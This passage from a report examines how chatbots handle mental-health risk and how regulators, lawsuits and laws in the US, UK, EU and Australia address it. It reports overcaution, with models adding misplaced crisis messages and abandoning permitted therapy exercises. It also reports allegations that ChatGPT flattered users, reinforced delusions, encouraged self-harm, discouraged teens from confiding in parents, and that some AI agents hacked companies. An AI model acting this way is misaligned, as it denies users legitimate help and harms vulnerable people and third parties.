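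The study also included exercises in cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts. When the researchers made the patient's situation more severe, the share of the task that one model completed fell from 92% to 71%. Other models added safety messages before continuing.

One reply to Suhas and colleagues is that reassurance is often right outside a therapist's office. Someone who describes a car crash to ChatGPT in the present tense may be alone and having a flashback, or may be at the scene of a real crash. The researchers accept that "you are safe" is benign in ordinary conversation. Their findings therefore matter most for therapy products, and for general-purpose chatbots when users make clear they are doing a planned exercise.

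The evidence that safety training caused the errors is indirect, because the researchers compared finished models, not the same model before and after safety training. Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only two of the 274 misplaced crisis messages, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accounted for 139, so a safety-trained model can learn when a crisis message is appropriate. The judges often disagreed about whether a reply suited the therapy (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the lowest scores came from only six scenarios involving imminent risk. The study shows that some models send crisis messages where they don't belong, which is a narrower conclusion than its title suggests.

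#### Privacy and disclosure

Most safeguards outside the model require software to read intimate messages, and some pass information to other people. Anthropic promises not to send Claude conversations to helplines and doesn't penalize accounts for using or ignoring the crisis resources. OpenAI's safety summaries store a record of a user's worst moments for a limited time, and a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to someone who was never at risk. In OpenAI's internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This result is reassuring about ordinary use but reveals little about the effect on the few people with mistaken summaries.

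People who know that a disclosure can trigger an alert may stop disclosing. A teenager might use a friend's account or switch to a chatbot without parental controls, and an adult who fears being taken to hospital might describe their feelings less openly. Developers would then see fewer warning signs and could mistake the drop for success, since none of their figures can show whether users became safer or just more guarded.

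### Safeguards not yet in wide use

A safety plan is a short list of a person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. Clinicians have long written these plans with suicidal patients, and Anthropic now directs some users to a free online version from Koko, a mental health nonprofit. The plan takes about five minutes to make, and Koko does not see the user's Claude conversations. Anthropic recommends making it when the person feels steadier, since it does not replace help in a crisis.

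In *Delusions by design?* (2025), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues suggest that people with a history of psychosis could work with their clinicians to write instructions for a chatbot while they are well. Somebody with bipolar disorder might list little sleep and sudden business ideas as warning signs, and ask the chatbot to suggest calling a named friend if they appear. This would partly solve the problem of implicit risk, because the chatbot would have specific signs to check for. It would not help people without a diagnosis, and a manic user might delete the instructions.

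Developers could also correct a harmful reply before the user sees it. In the SIM-VAIL experiment, rewriting one early reply made later replies only slightly safer, but a system that checked every reply might do more. Suhas and colleagues cite a study by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which the mental state of simulated users worsened in 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots. Adding a separate program called EmoGuard significantly reduced that rate. Nobody has shown that such a system protects real people.

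Partnership on AI (2026) wants companies to develop shared guidance, because chatbots now detect and respond to risk in different and often opaque ways. It proposes starting with suicide and self-harm, where developers already have the most safeguards.

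## Laws, regulators and government lawsuits

Developers adopted most of their safeguards voluntarily, but since 2025 some governments have made a few of them compulsory. Several US states set requirements for companion chatbots, which can maintain a relationship with a user over time. Other states restrict chatbots that offer therapy. States have also sued OpenAI under older, general laws on consumer protection and dangerous products. The table shows how far each approach covers the three harmful responses.

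| Approach | Suicide method information | Support for calorie restriction | Reinforcing mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on companion chatbots | Usually covered by rules on suicide and self-harm | Covered only if the law names eating disorders or treats them as self-harm | Not covered, though break reminders might help |
| Limits on AI therapy | Covered only if the company offers the chatbot as therapy | Same | Same |
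| Consumer-protection and product law | Covered if the chatbot was unsafe or the company misled people about its safety | Same | Same |

None of the laws described here names mania, and only a few name eating disorders.

### Duties on companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the chatbot must refer users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Companies must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

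If the company knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

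The law does not mention eating disorders or mania. A court might treat severe food restriction as self-harm, but the duty to refer applies only when a user expresses self-harm, so it would not cover someone who conceals anorexia and asks for a diet. The break reminder might help a manic teenager, but the law does not require one for adults.

It is also unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots. One analysis of the bill for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. But the law's definition depends on a chatbot's capabilities, not its marketing. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for other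 purposes too.

#### What the final law left out

An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of each one (California Assembly analysis). Companies would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Common Sense Media and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported an earlier version, while an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it (California Legislature analysis).

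The final law requires no audits, and companies must report only the number of referrals, which is a poor measure of safety. If two companies have equal numbers of users in crisis, and one reports 10,000 referrals while the other reports 2,000, the first may be better at detecting danger or may raise more false alarms. Neither number shows what else the chatbot wrote. The reports will contain no personal information, as FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes, so researchers cannot use them to learn what happened to people after a referral.

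#### New York, Washington and Congress

New York's companion law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Companies must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Like California's law, it does not name eating disorders or mania.

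Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires chatbot companies to have a protocol that covers expressions of self-harm "including eating disorders", and to take reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. The law depends on the company recognising the disorder, so it will be hardest to apply to users who present calorie restriction as fitness or discipline.

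US senators introduced two bills on minors and chatbots in autumn 2025. The GUARD Act would bar minors from companion chatbots, require companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer a chatbot that encourages minors to harm themselves. The CHAT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, and require the company to alert the parent if the minor expressed suicidal thoughts. Both bills focus on suicide and sexual content, and neither would protect adults with mania.

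### Limits on AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has restricted AI therapy since August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, and for some supporting tasks if the client consents, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions by itself. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

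The Illinois law applies to what a company offers, so a company that advertises an AI therapist violates it even if every reply is excellent. A general-purpose chatbot that encourages a manic user to stop taking medication may not be covered, because its developer never offered therapy. Companion sites are harder to classify, since a user may create a character called "Therapist" on a site that describes itself as entertainment.

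California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It prohibits AI products from implying that they hold a healthcare licence or that a licensed professional is providing the advice. This may stop some users from trusting a chatbot too much, but the law does not prohibit any of the three harmful responses if the chatbot implies neither.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. This definition excludes most general-purpose chatbots. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including how companies should test them and monitor them after release. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device, and the meeting did not create binding rules.

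### Consumer protection and product safety

General consumer-protection law has the widest reach because it is not limited to specific conditions. A state can argue that a chatbot was unsafe for people with eating disorders or mania even though no legislature has mentioned those conditions. But companies learn what the law requires only after a court rules or a case settles.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, how they limit that harm, and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry is a study and does not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, although the FTC can use what it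 learns in later enforcement.

State attorneys general have been more confrontational. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies demanding stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI.

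#### Florida's suit against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants. Four of its ten counts allege violations of Florida's consumer-protection law. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means harm to the health or safety of the community.

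Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while knowing it was dangerous. The state relies partly on the deaths of Adam Raine and others whose families have sued. It also alleges that ChatGPT makes "tips on eating disorders" readily available to children, and cites the CCDH test in which ChatGPT gave supposed 13-year-olds restrictive diets after a brief warning. The allegations closest to mania are that ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it and draws them deeper into delusions, and that OpenAI profits from the longer conversations.

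Some of Florida's evidence reveals little about ChatGPT. The complaint cites Clark's finding that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to isolate herself "90% of the time", but that figure covers ten chatbots, and ChatGPT was among the most cautious. The complaint also uses the Florida Atlantic University survey, in which teenagers reported what chatbots in general had told them. The private chat transcripts are more direct evidence about ChatGPT, but OpenAI disputes the families' account of them.

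Florida is asking the court for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a permanent ban on the alleged practices. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting verifiable consent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the day of filing, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

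The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Attorney General James Uthmeier argued that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

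Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects Florida's lawsuit to matter even if the state loses. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026), he suggests that other plaintiffs can copy its arguments and that legislators can use its list of alleged harms to decide what to prohibit.

#### The eight-state suits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same article reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating the company.

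The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and talk to it longer. They claim that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities. The suits also include claims unrelated to mental health, about AI agents that hacked other companies.

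The states are asking for civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

OpenAI responded that its protections for young users include parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model behaviour, and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to regulate the whole industry instead of one company. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, which it says reduces exposure to content about self-harm and eating disorders, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report.

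The states' allegations may all concern events before that launch, but the states doubt that the newer version is any safer. Common Sense Media reported in October that some of its protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)).

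#### Why the states chose consumer-protection law

A family that sues over a suicide has to prove that the chatbot contributed to that death, while a state seeking penalties for deception usually has to show only that the company made statements likely to mislead consumers. A deception case can therefore depend on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. Florida's negligence and product claims still require proof that ChatGPT caused harm.

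New Mexico used this approach to win a case against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties after the state argued that Meta had called its platforms safe for children while knowing they were not. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* calls that case the template for the October suits and predicts that OpenAI will argue, as Meta did, that free-speech law protects its product and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

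Winning such a case would not necessarily make the chatbot's replies safer, because a company can fix the deception by adding warnings and toning down its advertising. A warning that ChatGPT may give harmful diet advice would do little for a person with anorexia who wants that advice. The orders to change how ChatGPT works are therefore more relevant to the three responses than the penalties. But a judge would have to specify the changes, and the states, like developers, have difficulty defining a good reply to a user who hides an illness.

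### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services within its scope to prevent children from encountering content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or an eating disorder. For adults, the strictest duties apply to illegal content, which includes encouraging or assisting suicide but not ordinary advice on restrictive dieting.

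The UK's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom, the regulator, says the act applies to sites where users share chatbots they have created, and to chatbots that search multiple websites. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. That change would cover suicide method information much more clearly than responses that support calorie restriction or reinforce mania.

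The European Union's AI Act contains no specific rule on suicide or eating disorders. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could argue that a chatbot exploits a disability when it encourages someone with bipolar disorder to spend their savings. But the regulator would have to show that the system exploited the illness, and the developer could reply that the chatbot had failed to detect it.

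Australia has the most direct rules for children. Industry codes registered by its eSafety Commissioner have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 2026. They require companies to protect children from sexual conversations and from content that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies that break the codes can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do not cover mania, and they give adults with eating disorders much less protection than children. In October 2025, the commissioner also ordered four companion chatbot companies, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children.

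### Whether mandatory protocols improve replies

The main argument for compulsory protocols is that the companies with the weakest safeguards are the least likely to improve voluntarily. A legal minimum would probably make the most difference to companion apps, which on average did much worse than general-purpose chatbots in the comparison by Liao and colleagues. Outsiders can also check published protocols, and an injured user can point to a specific duty that the company failed to meet.

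Critics worry that companies will respond by sending a helpline number whenever a message contains an alarming word. Referrals are easy to automate and count, unlike good conversations. A company that fears lawsuits may also prefer a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all. The model that Judd and colleagues tested already told users to seek support in nearly every reply but seldom invited them to keep talking, a problem that more referrals would not have fixed.

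The wording of California's law gives the critics some support. Companies must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Taken literally, this could discourage a chatbot from asking whether a user is thinking of suicide, a question clinicians recommend asking. It is more sensible to read the law as an attempt to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, and it does not require a chatbot to end the conversation after a referral. A safe completion that includes a crisis line would comply. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by saying so.

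#### Free speech

In the United States, companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A broad ban on content about suicide could affect novelists, researchers and people who want to talk about their own lives. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a chatbot's output.

*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a case about human speech, suggests which limits on chatbot responses courts might uphold. The Minnesota Supreme Court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide because it covered too much protected speech. The court upheld a ban on assisting suicide, and held that instructing another person on methods could count as assistance. By that reasoning, a narrow rule against giving methods to a suicidal user is easier to defend than a rule against everything that might encourage suicide.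 A rule against praising a manic user's plans would be even harder to defend, because the same words are harmless to most people.

#### Access to help

Limits on AI therapy protect people from untested products, but they can also remove products that might help. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Slingshot AI had blocked its chatbot Ash in Illinois and was urging users there to complain to their legislators. The company argued that the state's law had banned Ash while leaving general-purpose chatbots free to cause harm. Slingshot AI has a commercial interest in that argument, but people in Illinois can still confide in ChatGPT, which performed worse than Ash on prompts about suicide and eating disorders in the company's own tests.

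One answer is that no large trial has shown that Ash treats any illness, and that states also require human therapists to prove their competence before they practise. States could also license AI products that pass clinical tests rather than ban them all. This would preserve some access but would not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose developer never applies for a licence.

#### Evidence of compliance and effect

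Some companies have changed their products under pressure from governments. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and cited questions from regulators as one reason. The company was also under pressure from lawsuits and news coverage, so the change cannot be credited to regulators alone.

Liao and colleagues tested companion apps between May and July 2026, after the New York and California laws had taken effect, and found many dangerous replies. This suggests that the laws had not made the apps safe everywhere. It does not prove that the companies broke the laws, because the researchers work mainly in Singapore and users in New York or California may get different safeguards.

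No study appears to have compared chatbot replies before and after one of these laws took effect. California's first official figures are not due until after 1 July 2027. They will count the referrals companies issued but won't measure whether the people who received them were safer.
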